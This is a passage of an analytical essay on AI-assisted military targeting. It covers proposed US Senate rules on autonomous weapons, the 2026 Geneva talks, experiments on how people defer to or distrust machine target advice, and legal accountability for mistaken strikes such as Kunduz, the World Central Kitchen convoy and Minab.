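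The provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which is hardly hostile to the technology. Its stated policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, sets out what the committee wanted:

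- operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the senior review and testing requirements would become law;
- the Pentagon would keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- nobody could use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The database could be especially valuable because near misses are far more common than inquiries. If investigators knew how often crews had stopped a weapon from attacking the wrong target, they could estimate its error rate without waiting for a disaster.

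The requirements for human judgement are weaker than they look. NOTUS notes that the bill does not define that judgement. A stop button helps only if the operator knows the weapon is about to make a mistake, and the crews in the earlier cases mostly did not. Supervision and manual control also require a working link, which the drones in Ukraine lose. Liang reports that the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work, faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

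Liang also links the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy on AI. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system that troops depend on.

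The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The Senate's rules will bind the Pentagon only as far as they survived the negotiations, and only if the bill becomes law.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, most states wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the negotiations.

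The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his government called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots said the result was diluted and would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

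The United States preferred voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated identification and targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties, in which case an early ban would mean more civilian deaths. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. It has also insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against national defence needs.

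Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. They argued that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind.

Russia is right that the duties of distinction and precaution already apply to whoever launches such a weapon. But those duties do not specify how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover, or whether its target profile may include people. Two commanders could both claim to follow the law while one sent a single drone after a radar and the other sent a hundred drones after anyone with a rifle. The US directive requires limits on time and area, which suggests that such limits are workable and that the United States mainly objects to making them binding.

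The difficulty of verification is a better argument for caution about a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone may need only different software to start choosing its own targets, so a state that kept to a treaty might not know whether its enemy had. Supporters could answer that a rule can still influence what companies build and what officers are willing to order, as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have done to some extent.

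Supporters negotiated both bans outside the consensus process, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined either one. Supporters could do the same for autonomous weapons, but the treaty would probably not bind two of the countries most likely to use them. If they keep negotiating in Geneva, any member state could again block a binding protocol when the experts finish in 2028.

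## Experiments on people who receive machine advice about targets

The Israeli military's account of Lavender and the US Senate's draft rules on autonomous weapons both rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do this by asking them to identify a target and then giving them advice that is sometimes wrong. They have found both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

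### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that participants deferred very strongly to a robot's advice. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

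The robot said it could be wrong. It disagreed with the participants at random in half of the 12 rounds, but the researchers didn't tell them this, or whether their answers were right.

| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |

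When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answers. If their initial answers were equally accurate whether the robot agreed or disagreed, their accuracy over all 12 rounds fell to about 63% for the students and 53% for the online group, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement also raised people's confidence by about 16 percentage points, although the robot's opinion contained no information.

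The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred as much to a projected robot as to a life-sized one in the room. Online, people reversed 68% of their identifications when a humanoid disagreed, 69% when the machine talked but did not look human, and 65% when it gave its opinions in a text box. The text box is the closest to a targeting display, so making military software less human would probably not reduce deference much.

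Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but following the robot would have been sensible if it had been as good as people supposed. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and a robot 80%, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the robot is

*(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 68%*

The online group rated the robot's ability 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly with almost no evidence. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but this would have been difficult in 12 rounds. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student about four times, and the random robot disagreed six times.

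People did keep some independent judgement. They reversed their answers less often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. They also reversed an answer of "civilian" less often than one of "enemy", so it was easier to dissuade them from a strike than to persuade them to make one.

### How experience of AI changes deference

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to the one aboard the Vincennes. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. In control rounds, they received no recommendation.

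Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They suggest that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better.

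The differences are fairly small, and the top of the curve depends on only the 25 participants who answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that a soldier who takes a short course on AI will become more deferential before becoming less so.

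People who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly also changed their answers less often after AI advice, about 18% of the time compared with more than 25% for those who had got every one wrong.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. Using a model, the researchers estimated that the rates were about 8% and 18% in the trials where the advice was wrong.

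The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets' training may explain the gap. However, the researchers did not assign the training at random, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust was much more common than blind trust. The figure probably overstates distrust because it counts everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, apparently including people who were right from the start and had no reason to change. The 702 civilians each did five easy rounds, and about 45% of those rounds included AI advice, for a total of roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The analysis contains 1,592, so it is very unlikely to have left out the trials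 where the person and the algorithm agreed.

Distrust of machines can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, although they are wrong that Aegis identified Flight 655 as an airliner. The crew did disregard the plane's correct altitude, which was shown on their own consoles.

### Serving soldiers and officers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and a colleague, reports the largest test on military personnel. It appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or distrust of the system, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers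 writes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system.

This is the best evidence against the assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer suggests. It does not show whether officers catch the computer's mistakes, because a reviewer can trust software less than a colleague and still approve a wrong target suggested by either. Trusting people can also be dangerous, as it was aboard the Vincennes and in Uruzgan.

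*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, also found that people were wary. Participants often questioned a robot's grasp of morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the robot's advice blindly. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die. People may also trust a computer more to identify a target, because that can seem more like a technical question than a moral one.

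*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a virtual reality experiment with 36 active-duty US soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. A figure in camouflage walked towards each soldier, who had to decide whether it was friendly or an enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian. Software drew a box around the figure and, in some rounds, also displayed a changing estimate of the threat, either as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots.

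The estimates had little effect on the overall number of errors, but they seem to have made the soldiers less cautious about distant figures. When a distant figure wore clearly enemy or friendly camouflage, soldiers who had only the box were wrong about 18% of the time when they identified it as an enemy. With either display, they were wrong a third of the time or more. The sample was small and the margins of error were wide. Still, the result is worrying because the estimate was least accurate for distant figures, which is probably when the soldiers relied on it most.

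### A reviewer who nearly always agrees

Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets, of which 900 are real. A reviewer who judges each one independently would reject 90 of the 100 wrong targets and mistakenly reject 90 of the 900 real ones. If the same reviewer sees the software's answer first, they accept it in 58% of disagreements, as Holbrook's students did. Two other reviewers each reject only 2% of the list. One chooses which targets to reject at random, and the other rejects only wrong targets.

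| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Precision of the approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90 | 10 | 99% |
| Independent at first, but gives way in 58% of disagreements | 38 | 62 | 93% |
| Rejects 2% at random | 2 | 98 | 90% |
| Rejects 2%, all of them wrong | 20 | 80 | 92% |

The third reviewer removes 20 names without improving the list. The fourth rejects no correct targets but still lets through 80 of the 100 wrong ones. If 10% of a list is wrong, a reviewer who rejects 2% of it can catch at most a fifth of the errors.

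Treating the software and the reviewer as two separate safeguards would therefore be a mistake. If each independently missed a tenth of the false targets, only one in 100 would get past both. But a reviewer who copies the software's answer lets through the same false targets as the software, even if the review takes much longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer reported for Lavender.

Even a perfect reviewer would agree with nearly perfect software almost every time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. A military could test for carelessness by mixing known false targets into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject.

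### How far the laboratory resembles a headquarters

Most participants in these experiments were civilians, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that wrong AI advice sharply reduced people's accuracy at matching faces. It suggests that people with nothing at stake may agree with advice more readily because they have little reason to check it. But real danger could also make people more likely to agree. The strike cell in Kabul feared letting a suicide bomber through, and people in that position might find a computer's warning very hard to dismiss.

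The advice in these experiments was also random, and wrong half the time. Software that unreliable would not stay in service for long, so the experiments exaggerate how often a reviewer has to catch an error. But they may understate how readily people accept each error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make this mistake more often when the automation is consistently accurate, presumably because they stop checking. A laboratory session of 10 or 12 rounds is too short to reproduce the effect of months of correct answers, which might make a reviewer complacent.

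The experiments also leave out some of the ways people failed in the real cases. Kahn and colleagues tested only whether people accepted a wrong recommendation, and acknowledge that they could not test whether people fail to act when the machine gives no warning. Some staff reportedly made the second mistake before the Minab strike. Most participants worked alone, while a real identification passes between several people. Holbrook's robot used remarks from a prepared set. A modern language model can give reasons and answer objections, which could make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive.

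*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people detected undersea threats when software pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve people's performance when they were alert. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A military that expects reviewers to catch mistakes at four in the morning would need to test them at that hour.

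*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on AI supervision more broadly, because most of it is either theoretical or tests people on artificial checking tasks, and little of it examines what supervisors do at work.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One simple remedy is to tell people how reliable the machine is. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tried this with a simulated aid for infantry, in which a device on a soldier's rifle queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet, much as IFF does with aircraft. They told some participants how reliable the aid was, and examined whether response bias, a person's general readiness to call a target hostile, could show how much people relied on it. Their study is one of several in which such information helped people rely on a machine appropriately, though in other studies people still did not trust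 or depend on the machine.

The West Point cadets also responded to this kind of information, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but a user told only that a system has passed its tests would not know that it fails in snow or from an unfamiliar angle.

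A display of uncertainty could give that warning for each target, but the soldiers in Gardony's study became less cautious when they had such a display. It would also mislead people if the software assigned high confidence to its mistakes, as the Air Force's experimental program did in 2021.

Explanations have a similar drawback. In *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the officers' aversion to it. This helps if the recommendations are right, but does harm if they are wrong and the explanation only sounds convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Designers should therefore test whether an explanation helps people reject bad targets, as well as whether it makes them approve more targets.

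Training looks promising, but the comparison with the cadets is weak evidence that it works. A better test would give some officers practice with a system's typical mistakes and others the usual course, then compare how many errors each group caught. The Army changed its Patriot training after 2003, but crews still made similar mistakes in later tests.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they decide for themselves first and then get the AI's answer as a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They base this partly on an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, though the participants were planning healthy meals rather than identifying targets.

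However, Holbrook's participants judged first, and most still changed their answers when the robot's advice differed. They could not look at the symbol again, so they had only a faint memory to compare with the advice. The cadets also answered first, but in the easier rounds they could check the aircraft against a guide and seldom followed wrong advice. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reviewer of suggested targets should record a judgement before seeing the software's score, and should be able to check the original video, phone records or reports if the two differ.

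## Who is held responsible for a mistaken strike

An officer who approves a wrong target on a computer's recommendation may help to kill civilians without committing a crime. The strikes in the previous sections led to reprimands, some payments and one captain's removal from command, but no one is known to have gone to prison for them.

### The forms of responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if none of their members committed a crime. A state that breaks the law of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). Victims can seldom enforce this, because states are generally immune from suits in each other's courts over their armed forces' conduct in war, and US law bars most claims over combat by American forces. Most of the money victims receive therefore comes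 as "ex gratia" or condolence payments, which governments make without admitting fault.

Individuals can be guilty of war crimes, which are serious violations committed with a guilty state of mind. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that the commander must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), that test applies to civilian superiors, while for military commanders it is enough that they should have known. In both cases, a subordinate must have committed a crime, and an honest mistake may not be one.

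Military discipline requires much less proof. A commander can reprimand or remove an officer, and a US court-martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for negligence alone.

Suits against manufacturers have mostly failed. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In 1992, a federal appeals court dismissed both claims in *Koohi v. United States*. It held that Congress had kept the government immune from suits over combat, and that suits against the companies would undermine that policy. Contractors also have a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Palantir could probably use similar arguments if the Minab families sued it in the United States.

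### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

War crimes usually require intent, though some courts also accept recklessness. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, whereas negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Kumar cites a 2003 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". The US military generally reads "wilfully" as requiring a deliberate act. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge.

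The choice of standard matters a great deal when a commander bombs a school in the belief that it is a barracks:

| What the commander thought | Crime requiring intent | Crime allowing recklessness | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knew of a serious risk that it was a school and attacked without a good reason | Usually no | Yes | Probably |
| Never thought to check | No | No | Yes, if checking was the commander's duty |
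| Checked carefully and was still wrong | No | No | No |

Lawyers disagree about whether a mistake must be reasonable to excuse the person who made it. Under article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind, so an honest belief can be enough even if it was careless. In US courts-martial, an honest mistake is enough for offences that require specific intent or knowledge, but for most others it must also be reasonable.

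The state's own liability is similarly disputed. Just Security argues that the target must actually be military, but that the United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief sufficient.

Defenders of the honest-mistake rule argue that prison is for people who chose to do wrong, and that soldiers who fear prosecution for every error may hesitate when delay could be deadly. Critics object that the rule rewards ignorance, since a commander who never opens the target folder has a better defence than one who opens it, has doubts and attacks anyway. Allowing convictions for recklessness doesn't fully remove that incentive, because a reckless person must have been aware of the risk. Requiring mistakes to be reasonable therefore makes most sense for discipline and for claims against the state, where no one faces a long prison sentence.

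### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship destroyed the main building of a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people: 24 patients, 14 staff and four people caring for relatives.

The Taliban had seized the city days earlier. Afghan troops, advised by US special forces, wanted air support for a raid on an intelligence agency building that they believed the Taliban were using. According to the US military's investigation, the AC-130's crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and their data link then failed. The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved farther away, which made their sensors less accurate. When they entered the building's coordinates, the system pointed them to an empty field. They searched nearby for something that matched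 the description received by radio, and settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended building.

When the aircraft later moved back, the coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. The US commander on the ground, who authorised the attack, could not see either place. Just before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the coordinates of the hospital, which was on the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

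MSF had again given US forces its location four days before the attack, and its staff began calling military officials about ten minutes into it. The military says the gunship fired for about half an hour, while MSF says it fired for about an hour.

In April 2016, US Central Command released about 3,000 redacted pages and announced that 16 people, including a general, had been disciplined. The penalties ranged from counselling to removal from command. Investigators found that some of the 16 had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges. In a statement that Kumar quotes, the military explained that the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

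MSF answered that an attack can be a grave breach of the law without being intentional. It said the penalties were out of proportion to the deaths and asked why the crew had not called off the attack when they were confused about the target. It also wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I. The commission could not investigate without the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it.

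MSF is right that some courts would accept recklessness as enough to convict. The crew had reason for doubt, since their instruments and the description pointed to different places. But they asked the ground team about the target and received confirmation, which makes it harder to prove that they knowingly risked civilians' lives. MSF's complaint about the process is more convincing. The military investigated its own people and decided that the case was not criminal, so no court considered whether they had been reckless.

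### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars in Gaza one after another, killing seven workers from the food charity World Central Kitchen. The charity had agreed its route with the Israeli military, and its logo was on the cars' roofs. The military's inquiry found that the drone operators had seen what they took for a gunman on an aid lorry and concluded that Hamas fighters were in the cars. Their camera could not show the logos in the dark, and the route details had not reached them. One operator had apparently mistaken a bag for a rifle.

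The army published a summary of its investigation four days later. It dismissed two officers, reprimanded three senior commanders and said the strikes had broken its own procedures. World Central Kitchen called for an independent commission, arguing that the army could not credibly investigate itself.

### What happened after each strike

| Case and deaths | Who investigated | What became public | Who was punished | Who was paid |
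|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 (290) | US Navy; the UN's civil aviation agency | A redacted report within weeks | Nobody | Iran received $131.8 million in a 1996 settlement, including $61.8 million for the families of 248 Iranian victims |
| Patriot, 2003 (3) | British and US boards | Summaries | A board recommended a reprimand for one US officer | No separate settlement made public |
| Uruzgan, 2010 (15 to 23) | A US Army general | A summary, then some 2,000 pages | Four officers reprimanded, two admonished | About $4,800 for each death and $2,900 for each wounded survivor |
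| Kunduz, 2015 (42) | US military | About 3,000 redacted pages | 16 people disciplined | About $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury |
| Kabul, 2021 (10) | US Air Force inspector general; Central Command | A public briefing, then 66 redacted pages | Nobody | The Pentagon offered condolence payments and help with resettlement |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 (7) | Israeli military; an Australian adviser reviewed its work | A summary after four days | Two officers dismissed, three commanders reprimanded | No payment announced that year |
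| Minab, 2026 (about 157) | A US general; a UN mission | The UN's report, but not the Pentagon's | Nobody publicly | No US payment announced |

The punishments depend partly on whether investigators could point to a broken rule, and do not follow the number of deaths. Investigators found broken rules in the Kunduz and World Central Kitchen cases, but said that the people involved in the Kabul strike had followed the law. Diplomatic pressure may also have mattered in the World Central Kitchen case, since six of the seven aid workers killed were foreigners from countries friendly to Israel.

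Payments varied even more. The United States paid $300,000 for each wage earner killed on Flight 655 and $150,000 for each other Iranian victim, but less than $5,000 for each death in Uruzgan. Iran had a case pending at the World Court, and the Uruzgan families had no comparable way to pressure Washington.

### Why prosecutors rarely bring charges

The required state of mind is the main obstacle, but there are others. US military law has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors must charge ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer quoted by Kumar, compares this to "forcing a square peg through a round hole". The evidence is usually secret, and the military that made the mistake controls it.

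International courts are seldom an alternative. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members of the International Criminal Court. Afghanistan is a member, so the court may have had jurisdiction over the Kunduz strike, but in 2021 its prosecutor set aside allegations against US forces to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State.

Mistaken strikes sometimes lead to prosecution. In 1994, US fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Captain Jim Wang, an officer aboard a radar plane, was the only person court-martialled, and the court acquitted him. In 2002, a US pilot bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four. The Air Force charged him with manslaughter but later dropped that charge, and reprimanded and fined him for dereliction. In both cases, the victims included allied troops, whose governments wanted an explanation.

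In January 2020, Iranian forces mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023 and sentenced the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison. An association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham that protected senior officials.

### Whether machines leave nobody to blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some attacks by autonomous weapons. The programmers could not foresee every decision and might have warned about the risk of errors. The commander who sent the weapon did not choose or control what it attacked. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible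 for the deaths.

Many governments hold that people and states remain responsible whatever the weapon does. In 2019, members of the UN weapons convention agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". A good argument for this is that a commander who can predict roughly what a weapon will attack is responsible for sending it, while sending an unpredictable weapon near civilians may itself be reckless.

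The reply works best for states, because reparation doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. It is weaker for commanders, because a commander who relied on a properly tested weapon might have made a reasonable mistake. Punishing that commander for a rare software error would be as unfair as Sparrow says.

However, nobody was imprisoned for the Vincennes, Uruzgan or Kabul strikes either, and people chose those targets. The gap in responsibility exists mostly because it is hard to prove a guilty state of mind when many people each knew only part of the truth. Software can widen the gap by adding more people, such as developers and testers, who each control a small part of the result. It can also narrow the gap by keeping records. Investigators knew what the Vincennes's radar had measured only because the ship's Aegis system recorded it.

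In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that in automated systems, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if that person had little real control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash to protect the driver.

The Patriot cases partly support this. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended punishing the tactical director for a failure that began with interference. Wang's trial may be another example, since the inquiry into the helicopters had found failures throughout the operation. The USS Gettysburg case fits less well, because investigators also blamed the ship's equipment, and the captain was in command of the ship, not just the nearest operator.

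Elish's account does not fit the Vincennes, where nobody was disciplined and Fogarty criticised the crew's handling of correct data more than the machine. It does not fit Kabul either. After Minab, some officials seem to have shifted blame from people onto AI by citing over-reliance on it, as Erfan reported. That explanation may be accurate, but it can also protect the people who decided how much to rely on AI. Just Security warned that software may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". If so, someone still had to accept that confidence instead of checking.

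### Whether the Minab strike was a war crime

US officials have said that they would never deliberately attack a school, but that answers only an accusation of intent. Just Security said the facts known soon after the strike fell well short of the Rome Statute's standard, because nobody in the targeting chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. It said the United States had probably still broken the law of war by failing to verify the target. In April, more than 100 US-based legal experts said that the strike probably violated that law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

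In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had attacked a school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). The mission called this an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the school was "intentionally targeted", but this means only that US forces aimed at the building, not that they knew it was a school.

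The finding has several weak points. The mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a far lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. It also had to infer what the Americans knew because the US government did not answer its three letters, Shalev (2026) wrote in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The claim that the attack was indiscriminate is disputable because the missiles were precise and the people who fired them apparently believed they were aiming at a military building. Under article 85 of Additional Protocol I, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm, though the ICRC's list of customary war crimes is broader. Rona (2026) wrote in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

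The mission also attributed recklessness to "the US", but a criminal court has to find that a particular person was reckless. An analyst knew in 2019 that the building was a school. Senior commanders reportedly knew in 2026 that they were relying on old intelligence. No public evidence shows that any one person knew both facts and approved the attack.

The commanders who bypassed the warnings are the most obvious people for a prosecutor to investigate. Their best defence may be that the risk for each target was small, even if they could expect several mistakes on a list of 1,000. Criminal law usually examines one attack at a time, so it deals poorly with risk that adds up across many attacks. Still, even a 1% risk of bombing a school can be unjustified if a ten-minute search could have ruled it out.

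Ynetnews also reports the mission's finding that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site but did not verify it sufficiently. That is hard to reconcile with accounts describing the school only as an old entry on a long list. Both could be true, but if new intelligence did draw attention to the site, failing to notice the school would be harder to excuse. Just Security also raises the unanswered question of whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the later ones.

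According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge because it does not require that anyone meant to hit a school. But prosecutors would have to identify a duty that a particular person neglected. US doctrine makes formal target vetting optional, so skipping it might not count as neglect, but ignoring an order to recheck old records probably would. The charge applies only to people in uniform, so it could not be brought against Hegseth. Kumar treats his cuts to civilian-protection staff as possible evidence of a wider pattern of recklessness.

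The families have turned to other courts. *‘They never came home’* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, describes a first civil hearing in Tehran in November. Iran says it has also filed lawsuits in the United States and four European countries (PressTV, *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries*, 2026). Immunity will probably defeat most of these claims, and the United States is very unlikely to pay a judgment from a Tehran court.

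### Proposals for closing the gap

One proposal is to log each targeting decision. A useful log would record the age of the evidence, what each reviewer saw, any warning that appeared, and who dismissed it and why. At Minab, such a record could show whether someone knowingly took a risk. In Uruzgan, the headquarters log that investigators received ended almost two hours before the attack, so they had to choose between conflicting memories. Officers may write defensively in such logs, though, and a record that someone clicked "approve" doesn't show what they understood. Requiring a short reason for overriding a warning would help with both problems, because even a blank or copied reason would be informative.

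Independent inquiries would address MSF's and World Central Kitchen's main complaint, and the UN mission on Iran also called for one (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). But an outside body without access to military records will have to guess at the most important facts, as the mission did. A national body of civilian investigators with security clearances could see the records. A legal deadline for publishing its findings would make it harder to hold a report until after an election, and would reduce the pressure for instant verdicts. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that the law of war is not suited to providing such verdicts.

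Such a body would have to decide whether witnesses' statements could be used to punish them. Witnesses speak more freely when their statements are protected, but families may want punishment. Civil aviation faces the same choice and usually separates the safety inquiry from any prosecution. Militaries already do something similar after many air crashes.

No-fault liability would make a state pay for every mistaken strike on civilians without anyone having to prove recklessness or negligence. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed a version of this in which states would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. No-fault liability would largely resolve Sparrow's worry about compensation, but not the one about blame. It also has an advantage over criminal trials in cases like Minab, where the knowledge was spread among many people, because it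 doesn't require proof that any one of them was at fault.

Critics can object that payments might become a licence to bomb, and that governments would dispute who was a civilian, as the Pentagon did after Barisha. Cost is a weaker objection. At the rates the United States paid for Flight 655, and counting the 34 adults killed at Minab as wage earners, the deaths there would cost

*(123 × $150,000) + (34 × $300,000) ≈ $28.7 million*

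A Tomahawk costs at least $2 million, so this total is less than the price of 15 missiles. At the Uruzgan rate, the total would be about $750,000. The higher rate would give commanders a better reason to pay ten more people to check the target list.
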